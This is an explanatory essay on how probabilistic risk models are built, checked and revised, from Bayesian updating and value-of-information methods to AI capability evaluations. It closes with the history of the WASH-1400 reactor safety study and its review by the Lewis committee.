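# Revising probabilistic risk models: when to do it, who reviews the change, and which assumption to test next

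## What a probabilistic risk model is and what revising it means

A probabilistic risk model is a set of explicit steps, probabilities and consequences from which an analyst calculates an estimate of harm. Nuclear engineers use such models to estimate how often a reactor core might melt, and seismologists use them to estimate how hard the ground may shake in the coming decades. More recently, AI developers and their critics have begun building them to estimate the harm a new AI system might do. The results inform building codes, operating licences and decisions about whether to release a product. Whenever new data arrive, a test fails, an accident happens or an outsider finds a mistake, the people responsible for the model must decide whether to change a number, rebuild part of the model or leave it alone.

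### Three questions and a chain of events

The most familiar definition of risk in this sense comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which reduces a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what follows if it happens? The analyst answers all three for each course of events they can think of, producing a triplet of scenario, probability and damage. The paper defines risk as the complete list of these triplets.

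An event tree shows how the probabilities combine. It starts from one event and branches at each yes-or-no question that follows. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches one that starts when a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, an AI model that can design convincing phishing schemes. The tree branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences catch the attack, and whether an attack they miss compromises critical infrastructure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of adaptation is 50%, that defences miss 20% of the resulting attacks, and that 1% of the missed attacks compromise infrastructure.

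| Scenario | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adapts the model | 0.5 | none |
| Attackers adapt it, defences catch the attack | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 1 million dollars |
| Defences miss the attack, infrastructure holds | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.099 | 10 million dollars |
| Defences miss the attack, infrastructure fails | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 400 million dollars |

Probability times loss comes to 400,000 dollars both for the attack that defences catch and for the infrastructure failure. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the slogan that risk is probability times consequence because the product hides the difference between a modest loss after four releases in ten and a catastrophe after one in a thousand. They preferred to plot the whole curve of probability against loss. Here it shows a 50% chance of losing at least 1 million dollars, a 10% chance of losing at least 10 million, and a 0.1%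 chance of losing 400 million. Since nobody knows the inputs exactly, they also drew a family of curves, one for each level of confidence.

The multiplication is only valid if each probability is conditional on the steps before it. The 1% has to be the share of attacks that end in compromise among those that have already beaten the defences. An analyst who takes it from the record of all attacks may be badly wrong, because attackers good enough to get past the defences are probably good at what comes next. If the proper figure is 10%, the final answer rises tenfold, to one in a hundred, even though no single input looked absurd. Touzet and colleagues give a similar warning about repeated phishing attempts. Attackers learn from their first hundred failures, so a model that treats the attempts as independent underestimates the chance of an eventual breach.

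The inputs may come from historical frequencies, experiments or, where data are scarce, expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. For AI, Touzet and colleagues argue that a score on a capability test is also only an input. It measures a source of danger, but an estimate of harm must also account for the attackers, the targets and the rest of the pathway.

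### Four changes that look alike from outside

If the developer in the example publishes an estimate of "one in a thousand" this year and a different one next year, a reader who sees only the two results cannot tell why it changed.

A revision may be a parameter update, which changes the numbers in a model but keeps its structure. For example, if new trials show that defences miss 30% of the attacks, the chance of the worst outcome rises from 0.1% to 0.15%. A revision may also be structural, which means it changes the steps, dependencies, methods or scope. For example, the analyst might add a route through a bribed employee or make the last probability depend on the attacker's skill. Touzet and colleagues separate two kinds of error that match this distinction fairly well. Estimation error comes from having a limited sample, and more data usually shrink it. Approximation error is the gap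 between the model and what it represents. More data won't fix it if, for example, the analyst is fitting a straight line to a curved relationship.

Correcting a mistake in the model is different from revising it. Suppose the analyst multiplied by 0.8, the share of attacks that defences catch, instead of 0.2, the share they miss. The published figure would then be 0.4%, four times too high, and would not follow from the model's own assumptions. Fixing the error requires only an arithmetic check, with no new evidence, and adds no knowledge about phishing. The correction also applies to every earlier result that used the faulty step.

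Finally, the wording may have changed. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, writing for the Hoover Institution in 2025, notes that qualitative assessments generally give results as adjectives, such as "small". Risk ratings such as "very low" and "low" are also adjectives, and each summarises an estimate. A team can move from "very low" to "low" because its estimate rose, because it redrew the boundary between the ratings, or because the old word had come to sound too reassuring. If a rating covers a wide enough range, the estimate can also rise tenfold without changing the rating.

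The statistician George Box observed in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982) that analysts can often express the same assumption through either a model's structure or its numbers. For example, they can assume that measurements follow a bell curve, or they can allow a wider family of curves and fix its shape parameter at the value that gives a bell curve. Similarly, leaving the bribed employee out of the chain amounts to giving that route a probability of zero.

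### Bayes' rule and the negative test

For parameter updates there is a standard method. Bayes' rule starts from a prior, the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and yields a posterior, the probability afterwards. It is easiest to apply in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the ratio is below one, the evidence is more probable if the hypothesis is false, so it is counterevidence.

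Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system has some dangerous capability. The developer runs an evaluation, a planned test of what the system can do, which detects the capability 80% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. The result is negative. The probability of a negative result is 0.20 if the system has the capability and 0.95 if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives about 1 to 43, which is a probability of 2.3%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such systems, 100 have the capability, and the test misses 20 of them. It correctly clears 855 of the other 900, so 20 of the 875 negative results, or 2.3%, come from systems with the capability.

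Now suppose the test detects the capability only 30% of the time, perhaps because the testers were poor at drawing it out. It misses 70 of the 100 capable systems, so 70 of the 925 systems that test negative are capable, or 7.6%. The risk after a negative result is now more than three times what it was with the higher detection rate, and the result lowers the risk by only about a third as much. The developer's beliefs about the test matter as much as its result. A developer who gives even odds to the two detection rates would put the risk at 5%.

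If the rule is to release only when the probability is below 5%, the detection rate is a key assumption, meaning that its failure would change the conclusion or the decision based on it. The false-alarm rate is not a key assumption, at least for a negative result, because doubling it to 10% only moves the answer from 2.3% to 2.4%. There are methods for ranking assumptions in this way. Repeating the test raises the structural question of whether the two tests are independent. If they are, a second negative result with the same 80% detection rate would cut the probability from 2.3% to about 0.5%. But if the second test is bound to miss whatever the first one missed, it adds nothing, and a developer who multiplies as if the tests were independent makes the same mistake as the phishing analyst.

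### Why updating cannot expose a wrong structure

An assumption with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. No amount of data on phishing will add the bribed employee to a chain that left him out. Someone who learns only by Bayes' rule can therefore never come to believe a possibility that the prior excluded, and Gelman and Shalizi (2010) base their argument in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* on this limit. If every candidate on the list is false, more data tend to shift probability towards the candidates that fit the data best, but these may still give a very inaccurate estimate of the quantity that matters.

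Box gave an example in which three models have probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998 after some data are observed, so the third looks almost certain. But suppose there is a fourth model that nobody has thought of, and the data make it a thousand times more probable than the other three together. If it had been on the list, the third model's probability would have been about 0.001. The analyst could not have discovered this from the original calculation, because its probabilities only compare the listed models with one another.

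Kaplan and Garrick had faced a similar complaint about reactor studies, that the dangerous scenarios are the ones nobody has listed. They added a category called "other" to the table of scenarios. Analysts use Bayes' rule to estimate its frequency from the fact that no such event has happened so far. This is useful for an industry with a long record. Starting from a flat prior, a thousand reactor-years without a surprise give 95% confidence that surprises happen less than about three times per thousand reactor-years. Two years of experience with a new technology give a bound of one and a half surprises a year, which is too loose to be much use. The frequency also doesn't measure how bad a surprise would be. Gelman and Shalizi are sceptical about adding a similar "none of the above" option to a set of whole models. They argue that even if somebody could work out how probable the data are under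 that option, adding it would generally shift the other models' probabilities substantially.

### Checking a model against its own predictions

A separate calculation does work. Box called it criticism to distinguish it from estimation. The analyst determines which results would be likely if the model were true, then checks whether the actual result is one of them.

His worked case has ten trials, each a success or a failure. The analyst expects a success rate of about 20%, and holds that view as firmly as twenty earlier trials would justify. If three trials succeed, the model gives a total probability of 0.42 to results no more likely than this one, which is no reason to doubt the model. If eight succeed, that probability is 0.0013. Bayes' rule gives an answer in both cases. After eight successes the new average is 40%, far from both the prior (20%) and the data (80%). The standard deviation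 is 0.088, against 0.087 before the trials, so the estimate would look reasonable to anyone who saw only the posterior. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, concluded that people should draw conclusions from the posterior only after a check of this kind has failed to discredit the model.

Gelman and Shalizi recommend checking a fitted model by simulating many data sets from it and comparing them with the real one, preferably in a graph. Gelman's research on American voting gives an example. He and his colleagues began with a model in which some states leaned more Republican than others but income had the same effect on votes in every state. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that the assumption about income was wrong. They then let the effect of income vary by state and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was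 much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true, and they didn't need a rival model to see that the first one had failed.

Some Bayesians object that such checks use the data twice, to fit the model and then to test it, and so have little power to detect faults. Gelman replies in *Gelman at the PSA* (2016) that a check has low power when it tests an aspect of the data that the model fits almost automatically. That seems right, but it also implies that passing such a check is very weak evidence for the model. Gelman and Shalizi accept this when they borrow the idea of severity from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, under which a pass counts in a model's favour only to the extent that a wrong model would probably have failed. The 30% detection rate discussed earlier limits what a pass shows about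 an AI system in the same way.

### Revising on noise, defending a failed model

A team that checks its model carefully can still revise it unnecessarily, because a failed check may be noise. Three successes where the model predicted two don't justify a revision, and a team that runs twenty independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one failure even if its model is perfect. A real failure may not matter either. Gelman and Shalizi point out that in social science enough data will reject any model now in use, so what matters is whether the misfit undermines the conclusion people want to draw.

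The team can instead defend a model that has failed. Predictions never follow from a core assumption alone; they also need auxiliary assumptions about instruments, samples and circumstances. This is the Quine–Duhem thesis, and it means that a determined defender can always blame an auxiliary assumption. Sometimes that assumption is at fault, and Gelman and Shalizi mention checking it by looking for evidence that bears on it separately. The developer with the negative test could run the same test on systems that certainly have the capability and count how often it misses it. Box described an extreme form of the defence, in which an analyst who is certain of the 20% success rate reports 20% after any result, without violating Bayes' rule.

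Guarding against one of these errors makes the other more likely. A team that demands overwhelming evidence before changing its model will seldom react to noise but will often revise too late. Teams in nuclear safety, earthquake hazard, climate science and AI risk have all had to strike this balance, and three questions help in judging how they did it.

Judging a revision requires knowing what prompted it, who reviewed it, and which assumption the result depended on most. New data, a failed check, an accident and a critic's letter justify different amounts of change, and a revision with no evidence behind it may only change the wording. A model's builders know best where its shortcuts are, but they also have the most reason to blame the auxiliary assumptions. This is the argument for external review, which is examination by people outside the team, whether or not they can block the model's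 use. In the negative-test example, the conclusion depended most on the detection rate, which the test result could not supply.

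## How to find the assumption that most needs evidence

A risk model can contain dozens of assumptions, and a team usually has the time and money to investigate only a few. The negative-test example had so few inputs that trying different values was enough to show how much the detection rate mattered. Larger models need a more systematic method. Some methods measure how far the model's output moves when an assumption changes, some grade how weak its evidence is, and some estimate whether learning more about it could change a decision.

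An assumption can have one of these properties without the others. A company's guess about which weekday attackers prefer may lack evidence but have no effect on the company's estimated losses. The cost of a data breach may affect the estimate strongly, but a company that has paid for hundreds of breaches has little left to learn about that cost. And if the law requires a safeguard, learning more about attackers won't change whether the company buys it.

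A small example with invented numbers shows how the methods differ. A company expects either 2 or 6 cyberattacks a year, and considers both equally likely. It thinks each attack's probability of success is either 0.01 (80% likely) or 0.10 (20% likely). The two uncertainties are independent. A successful attack costs 100 million dollars, and a safeguard costing 15 million a year would eliminate the risk. On average there are 4 attacks a year, each with a 0.028 chance of success, so the expected loss is 4 × 0.028 × 100 million, or 11.2 million a year. That is less than the safeguard costs, so a company that cares only about its average costs doesn't buy it.

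### Varying one input at a time

In a one-way sensitivity analysis, the analyst moves one input from a low value to a high one, holds the others fixed and records how much the output changes. With the success probability at its average, increasing the number of attacks from 2 to 6 raises the expected loss from 5.6 million to 16.8 million. With the attack rate at its average, increasing the success probability from 0.01 to 0.10 raises the expected loss from 4 million to 40 million. Analysts often show these ranges in a tornado plot, a stack of horizontal bars with the longest at the top, which here would be the bar for the success probability.

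The length of a bar depends on where the analyst holds the other inputs. If the success probability stays at its most likely value, 0.01, varying the attack rate moves the loss only from 2 million to 6 million, so the attack rate seems to matter little. At a success probability of 0.10, the same variation moves the loss from 20 million to 60 million. An analyst who varies each input while holding the other at its average never sees the 60 million loss, which occurs only when both inputs are at their worst.

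Setting inputs to their medians instead of averaging over their uncertainty can change the headline estimate. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) built an example model of how many strokes a population would avoid each year if traffic emitted half as much fine-particle pollution. The estimate was 329 with every input at its median and 375 when they averaged over the uncertainty in all the inputs. The two differ because the model is not linear. They also varied the four parameters of the pollution-stroke curve together, since these are strongly correlated and any study of the curve would inform all of them.

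One-way analysis is crude, but many teams don't publish even that. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) catalogue the flaws found in safety risk assessments, drawing on the literature, published peer reviews and their own experience as reviewers. They report that assessments rarely show how sensitive the final result is to each uncertainty.

### Shares of the variance

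A tornado plot that runs from the lowest value to the highest ignores how likely those values are. Variance-based methods take this into account. The analyst starts with the variance of the output, which is the average squared distance from its mean, and works out how much of it would disappear on average if someone revealed the true value of one input. For an output Y and an input φ, the share is:

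S(φ) = [Var(Y) − E(Var(Y | φ))] / Var(Y)

These shares are called first-order Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. In the example, the expected loss given the true inputs is 2, 6, 20 or 60 million, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and its variance is about 291. Learning the attack rate would remove 11% of this variance on average, and learning the success probability would remove 71%. The remaining 18% comes from the interaction between them, since extra attacks do far more damage when each is likely to succeed. A "total" index also includes each input's interactions, which gives 29% for the attack rate and 89% for the success probability.

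Larger models need simulation. The analyst draws several thousand sets of inputs, runs the model on each, plots the output against one input and fits a flexible curve through the points. The variance of the curve's heights estimates how much of the output's variance that input explains, and the scatter around the curve estimates how much would remain if the input were known. When Jackson and colleagues did this for their stroke model, the standard deviation of the estimate was 188 strokes. Learning the true share of pollution that comes from transport would have cut it to about 135, removing nearly half the variance. For the relationship between pollution and stroke, the remaining standard deviation ranged from 155 to 168 depending on how they fitted the regression, so small differences between inputs are weak grounds for ranking one above another.

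An input's share of the variance does not show whether more evidence about it could change the decision. If the safeguard cost 70 million a year, the company should refuse it even in the worst case, yet the shares would still be 11% and 71%. The shares also depend on the ranges the analyst chooses. If the analyst gives a poorly supported input a narrow range, it will contribute little to the variance, so the analyst may not investigate it.

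### Grading the evidence

To catch that mistake, someone has to check where the numbers came from. Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed a notation for this in 1990, according to *Towards a Synthesis*. The notation gives each number a unit, a spread, a judgement of reliability and a "pedigree", which is a set of scores for how people produced the number. *Towards a Synthesis* applies their method in three case studies and argues that quantitative techniques give only a partial insight into uncertainty.

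PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, publishes a version for emissions data with four criteria, each scored from 0 to 4. The last two columns below apply it to the company's inputs, assuming the company counts attacks from its own logs but took the success probability from a consultant's impression of other firms.

| Criterion | What earns a 4 | What earns a 0 | Attack rate | Success probability |
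|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy: is this the quantity wanted? | Exact measure | No clear relation | 3 | 2 |
| Empirical basis | Controlled experiments, large direct samples | Crude speculation | 3 | 1 |
| Methodological rigour | Best practice in an established discipline | No discernible rigour | 3 | 2 |
| Validation | Comparison with independent measurements | None | 2 | 0 |

Dividing each total by the maximum of 16 gives a strength of 69% for the attack rate and 31% for the success probability. PBL's guidance then plots strength against each input's contribution to the spread of the output. The inputs to work on are those with weak support and a large contribution, such as the success probability. An input with weak support can wait if it contributes almost nothing. An input that has strong support but contributes a lot probably reflects real variability in the world, which more research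 will not remove.

The scores are expert judgements, and experts disagree, so PBL recommends asking several and plotting the lowest and highest score for each criterion. An average would hide the disagreement. A total score can also mislead, because a high score for method can offset a complete lack of validation. A poor score doesn't show how wrong the number is or in which direction, so it can't show whether correcting the number would change what the company does.

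### What it is worth to learn more

Value-of-information methods start from the decision. The value of a piece of information is the expected improvement in the decision from learning it first, so information that could not change the decision is worth nothing. Write d for the decision, θ for all the uncertain inputs and L(d, θ) for the resulting cost, including the price of any safeguard. The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is:

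EVPI = min over d of E[L(d, θ)] − E[min over d of L(d, θ)]

The first term is the expected cost of the best decision available now. The second is the average cost if the company could learn every input exactly and then decide. For a single input φ, the corresponding quantity is the expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI:

EVPPI(φ) = min over d of E[L(d, θ)] − E[min over d of E(L(d, θ) | φ)]

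Here the company learns only φ, and chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost given what it still doesn't know.

For the company, the first term is 11.2 million, the expected loss without the safeguard. If it learns that the attack rate is 2, the expected loss is 5.6 million and it still doesn't buy the safeguard. If it learns that the rate is 6, the expected loss is 16.8 million, so it buys the safeguard for 15 million and saves 1.8 million. The rate turns out to be 6 half the time, so learning it is worth 0.9 million a year.

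If the company instead learns that the success probability is 0.01, the expected loss is 4 million and the decision stays the same. If it learns that the probability is 0.10, the expected loss is 40 million, and buying the safeguard saves 25 million. The company gives the higher value a 20% chance, so learning the success probability is worth 5.0 million. Learning the attack rate as well adds no value, because it can't change the decision once the success probability is known: the expected loss is at most 6 million at the lower probability and at least 20 million at the higher one.

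The results change with the price of the safeguard, although nothing about the attackers has changed:

| Yearly price of the safeguard | Value of learning the attack rate | Value of learning the success probability | Value of learning both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 0.9 million | 5.0 million | 5.0 million |
| 45 million | 0 | 0 | 1.5 million |
| 70 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 70 million, the safeguard costs more than the worst possible loss. At 45 million, no plausible value of either input alone would justify buying it, but 6 attacks combined with a success probability of 0.10 would. A team that valued evidence on each input separately would wrongly conclude that more evidence couldn't change its decision.

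Madan, Ades and colleagues (2014), in *Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information*, treat the single-input value as an upper limit on what a new study can gain, because real studies don't give perfect answers. Suppose the company can commission a test of its defences with the same error rates as the earlier capability test. It raises an alarm 80% of the time if the success probability is 0.10 and 5% of the time if it is 0.01. The chance of an alarm is then 20%, and an alarm raises the expected loss to 32.8 million. Buying the safeguard at that point saves 17.8 million, so the test is worth 20% of that, or about 3.6 million. If the test catches weak defences only 30% of the time, it is worth about 1.1 million. A test costing 2 million would therefore be worth running only in the first case.

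### Two calculations from health research

Health economists have used these methods for years to decide which studies to fund. Jackson and colleagues applied them to their stroke model. They supposed that a government would adopt the traffic policy only if it expected to prevent at least 500 strokes a year. The estimate was 375, so the government would not act. Learning every input exactly would be worth the equivalent of 31 strokes a year. Learning only the share of pollution that comes from transport would be worth 14, compared with 5 for the curve linking pollution to stroke and less than 1 for the background level of pollution.

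In *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating*, Glynn, Griffin and colleagues (2024) address a question closer to revising a risk model. They ask which numbers in an old model an analyst should update when there isn't time to search the literature for all of them. Their test case, loosely based on a real model but used only as an illustration, compares two breast cancer treatments. Treatment B is more intensive than treatment A and targets a section of the breast. The model has 21 uncertain inputs and measures benefits in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health.

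Learning the true value of every input was worth 3.37 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a year across the 24,799 patients diagnosed annually in the United Kingdom. Only two inputs had any value when learned alone: the effect of treatment intensity on local recurrence of the cancer, at 0.36 QALYs, and the effect of the new targeting method, at 0.19. Learning both was worth 2.41 QALYs, which is 71.5% of the total and far more than the sum of their separate values. Learning the baseline rate of recurrence was worth nothing alone, but learning it along with the other two was worth roughly the full 3.37.

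Because of such combinations, Glynn and colleagues rank inputs step by step, picking the most valuable input, then the one that adds most to it, and so on until no remaining input adds value. They also ranked the same inputs by how much a 1% change in each moved the result. In that ranking, the baseline rate of recurrence came first, with 46% of the total movement. The quality of life of patients with a recurrence came second, although learning it would have added almost nothing to the decision. The effect of the new targeting method dropped to fourth, so an analyst who considered only the top three inputs would have missed it.

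However, the 71.5% is a share of a small total. In the model, treatment B already had a 99.5% chance of being more cost-effective. At 13,000 pounds per QALY, perfect knowledge of every input would be worth about 44,000 pounds for each year's patients, so a commissioner might reasonably decide not to update anything.

### What the calculation leaves out

Value-of-information methods can assess only the uncertainties that someone has included in the model. Suppose the bribed employee from the phishing example would let in a successful attack in one year out of twenty, and the safeguard would stop it. The expected loss would rise by 5 million to 16.2 million, so the company should buy the safeguard for 15 million. But if the model omits the employee, neither these calculations nor Bayes' rule can add him.

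Real models have gaps of this kind, sometimes deliberately. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that AI risk assessors should focus their effort where the value of information is highest. They suggest identifying those areas through sensitivity analysis and the expert disagreements that most affect the result. Their own model could include a "leak" term for unlisted routes to a successful attack, much like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. They set this term to zero for simplicity, so learning about unlisted routes has no value within the model, though they acknowledge that the term matters and that their list of routes may be incomplete.

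A wider objection is that value-of-information figures inherit all the model's errors, including errors in the probabilities. If the company were certain that the success probability was 0.01, it would calculate an expected loss of 4 million and find that no study of either input was worth paying for. An overconfident company can therefore conclude that nothing needs checking, even though the method is supposed to identify what to check. Glynn and colleagues accept much of this. For their rankings, they assume that the existing model was fit for purpose and that its stated uncertainties were reasonable. They expect analysts to assess doubts about the model's structure mostly by judgement, and want the calculation to be only one consideration in the decision.

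One reply is to repeat the calculation with different probabilities. If the company gives the higher success probability a 5% chance instead of 20%, learning the true success probability is worth 1.25 million. At 40%, the company would buy the safeguard, and learning the true value is worth 6.6 million because the company might find that it can drop the safeguard. The amount varies fivefold, but in all three cases learning the success probability is worth more than learning the attack rate. So inaccurate amounts may still rank the assumptions correctly.

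Another response is to include the doubt in the model. Jackson and colleagues consider a city that has not measured its own transport share and borrows a regional average. They add a bias term for the difference, with its spread set so that they are 90% sure the city's figure is no more than 20% above the region's. When they widen this margin to 50%, measuring the city directly becomes relatively more valuable and refining the regional average less so. Without the bias term, new data from the city and the region would count as equally relevant.

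These replies work well for doubts that somebody can express as a range of numbers, but not for a route nobody has thought of. The original estimate of 11.2 million, the tornado plot and the variance shares all have the same gap. The danger specific to value of information is that a team may read a value of zero as proof that it has nothing left to investigate.

### Registers, rival models and reviewers

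An assumption register lists what a model takes for granted, including assumptions that never appear as numbers. A useful entry records why the team believes the assumption, which results depend on it, who is responsible for it and what observation would show that it had failed. Recording the dependent results matters because estimates that look separate may rest on the same assumption. Rae and colleagues count it as a flaw if an assessment's recommendations don't provide for tracking assumptions, confirming them empirically where needed or keeping the assessment current. They describe a report in which one section accepted a hazard because of a protective measure and referred the reader to another section for details. That section said the engineers had abandoned the measure because of technical problems.

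The assumptions that most need recording are often ones that nobody remembers making. Rae and colleagues found an estimate that a mechanical containment system had a 1 in 10⁷² chance of failing when needed. The estimate assumed that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently, which would give that figure if each bolt had a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Studying individual bolts could not have corrected the result by much, because the error was in multiplying the twelve probabilities together. PBL's *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments* concerns long chains of calculations linking several computer models. The output of one model often doesn't fit the input of the next, so analysts make further assumptions to connect them. The method gives analysts and stakeholders a structured way to discuss how much subjective judgement these assumptions contain.

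A register can only list assumptions that someone has noticed. Having a second team build a model independently can reveal more of them, because any difference between the results must come from something the teams did differently. Rae and colleagues review benchmark exercises in which several teams estimated the chance that a gas release from the same industrial plant would kill civilians. The teams had the same source data but chose their own methods, and their answers commonly differed by more than a factor of a thousand, and in some cases by a factor of a million. A team that looked only at the uncertainty within its own model might not have known that the estimates could differ so much. Agreement between teams is weaker evidence than disagreement, since the teams may have made the same mistake.

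Teams can also ask outsiders to look for missing hazards. A reviewer can prove a list of hazards incomplete by finding one real hazard that it omits, although no test can prove the list complete. Accident records are a good place to search. Rae and colleagues cite a study by Suokas and Pyy that compared the hazard analyses of several chemical plants with the accidents and incidents that those plants recorded over the following years. The analyses had significant gaps. They were best at identifying physical failures and worst at identifying problems of management and design, which suggests that a reviewer with limited time should look for management and design problems first.

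Rae and colleagues found limited evidence that such reviews are effective, though they consider expert review indispensable because risk assessment has no built-in way of detecting errors. If a reviewer does find a missing route, the team can immediately add it to the model with a rough probability and a wide range, and then calculate the value of learning more about it.

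## Nuclear reactor risk models from 1975 to today's peer-review rules

Nuclear engineers could describe the damage a reactor accident might do long before they could estimate its likelihood. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a report on the consequences of a major accident at a civilian plant. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that some of the experts consulted for the report refused to give any probability. A contractor tried in the mid-1960s, but the Commission did not publish the resulting estimates, which ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10,000 trillion a year for a catastrophic accident.

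In 1972, after a senator asked to see that unpublished work, the Commission began a new study under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study took sixty people three years and cost about 4 million dollars. By the time they finished, Congress had abolished the Commission and given its regulatory duties to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the work as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Engineers usually call it WASH-1400, after its report number.

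### Event trees and fault trees

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, because the fragments of split uranium atoms keep decaying. If nothing removes that heat, the fuel melts. Rasmussen's team considered two broad ways this could happen. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a break or an open valve lets the cooling water escape. In a transient, a disturbance such as a power cut forces the reactor to shut down. Either can melt the core if the back-up systems then fail. The team drew an event tree for each kind of starting event, branching on whether each safety system worked, and kept the paths that ended in a melted core.

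To fill in the branches, they needed the probability that a whole safety system would fail, but there were few or no such failures to count, so they calculated it with fault trees. A fault tree starts from the system's failure and works backwards to the component failures that could cause it. An AND gate means that everything below it has to fail, and an OR gate means that one failure is enough. Engineers have records of how often pumps, valves and operators fail, so they can use the tree to estimate the probability of a system failure that nobody has seen.

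For example, suppose that a plant needs emergency cooling once in ten years on average. Two pumps draw water from one tank, and either pump is enough. Each pump fails on one demand in 100, and the tank fails on one in a million. Cooling is lost if pump A AND pump B fail, OR if the tank fails, so the frequency of core damage is:

0.1 × (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.000001) = 0.0000101 a year

That is about once in 99,000 years. The real study combined thousands of such paths and estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The team thought the estimate might be wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction. An Executive Summary for general readers put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion a year. It also claimed that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people.

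Nobody could check the core-melt figure directly, because commercial reactors of the types in the study had run for only some 200 reactor-years, without a melt. Starting from a flat prior, that record gives 95% confidence only that melts happen less than once in about 67 reactor-years. The study's figure was 300 times lower than that limit, and the difference depended entirely on the study's event and fault trees.

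### What the Lewis committee found

In 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear regulation, complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. He asked for a new summary. The NRC offered a technical review instead and appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis. Some had criticised the study, some had defended it and others had not been involved. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) endorsed event trees and fault trees but found many of the study's calculations deficient.

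Lewis's committee could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. It was certain that the stated uncertainty, a factor of 5, was too small, but it didn't have time to calculate a replacement. Rasmussen's team had pushed the estimate up by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, and may have pushed it down by treating fires and earthquakes as negligible, an assumption the committee doubted. The team had also studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without widening the uncertainty range. Many of those 98 lacked an automatic pump trip that made one accident path ten times less likely in one of the reactors studied.

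Common-cause failures were the hardest problem. The example above assumes that the two pumps fail independently. If 5% of pump failures came from something that disabled both, such as a maintenance mistake made on both pumps, the chance of losing both would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000, and the estimate of core damage would rise almost sixfold.

Rasmussen's team had handled such dependence by calculating a lower and an upper bound and taking a point between them. For example, they estimated how often three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core, would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If failures are independent, all three fail once in a trillion attempts, which was the lower bound. For the upper bound, the team assumed that when one rod failed, the other two would also fail one time in 100, giving one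 in a million. They multiplied the bounds and took the square root, which gave one in a billion.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low, and there was no reason to place the true value midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the same bounds is about one in 2 million, 500 times higher than the logarithmic midpoint. The committee preferred a later analysis by NRC staff, who had learned that the shutdown system of an American-designed reactor in Germany had failed a test, the one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the system would be out of action roughly 0.006% of the time. That is four to five times the study's estimate of shutdown failure. A single event is weak evidence, but readers can see what the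 estimate depends on.

The committee called the study inscrutable because it was so difficult to follow any one calculation through the report, and blamed this for much of the failure of peer review. Rasmussen's team had circulated a draft in 1974 and received about 90 letters. The committee thought the team had ignored or evaded some good criticisms. It also complained that people in the nuclear debate called any letter from anyone a "peer comment", which made the serious ones harder to pick out, and that some NRC staff had become too defensive to tell serious comments from the rest.

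Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, an industry-side analysis, reached the same conclusion about the uncertainty but a different one about the direction of the error. It concluded that the study's mean risk was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars too small by a factor of 13.

In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress the commission's response (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. It also said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable, though it had no better estimate to replace it. It told its staff to send out the study only with the Lewis report, and to find out which past licensing decisions had relied on the study's numbers. The NRC still wanted to use risk models more widely, particularly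 to compare accident paths or designs.

The staff also had to warn readers not to place high confidence in estimates far below what experience could support. Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the committee, had made this point in a dissenting footnote, where he doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the probability of a meltdown was well below the limit set by experience.

### Three Mile Island

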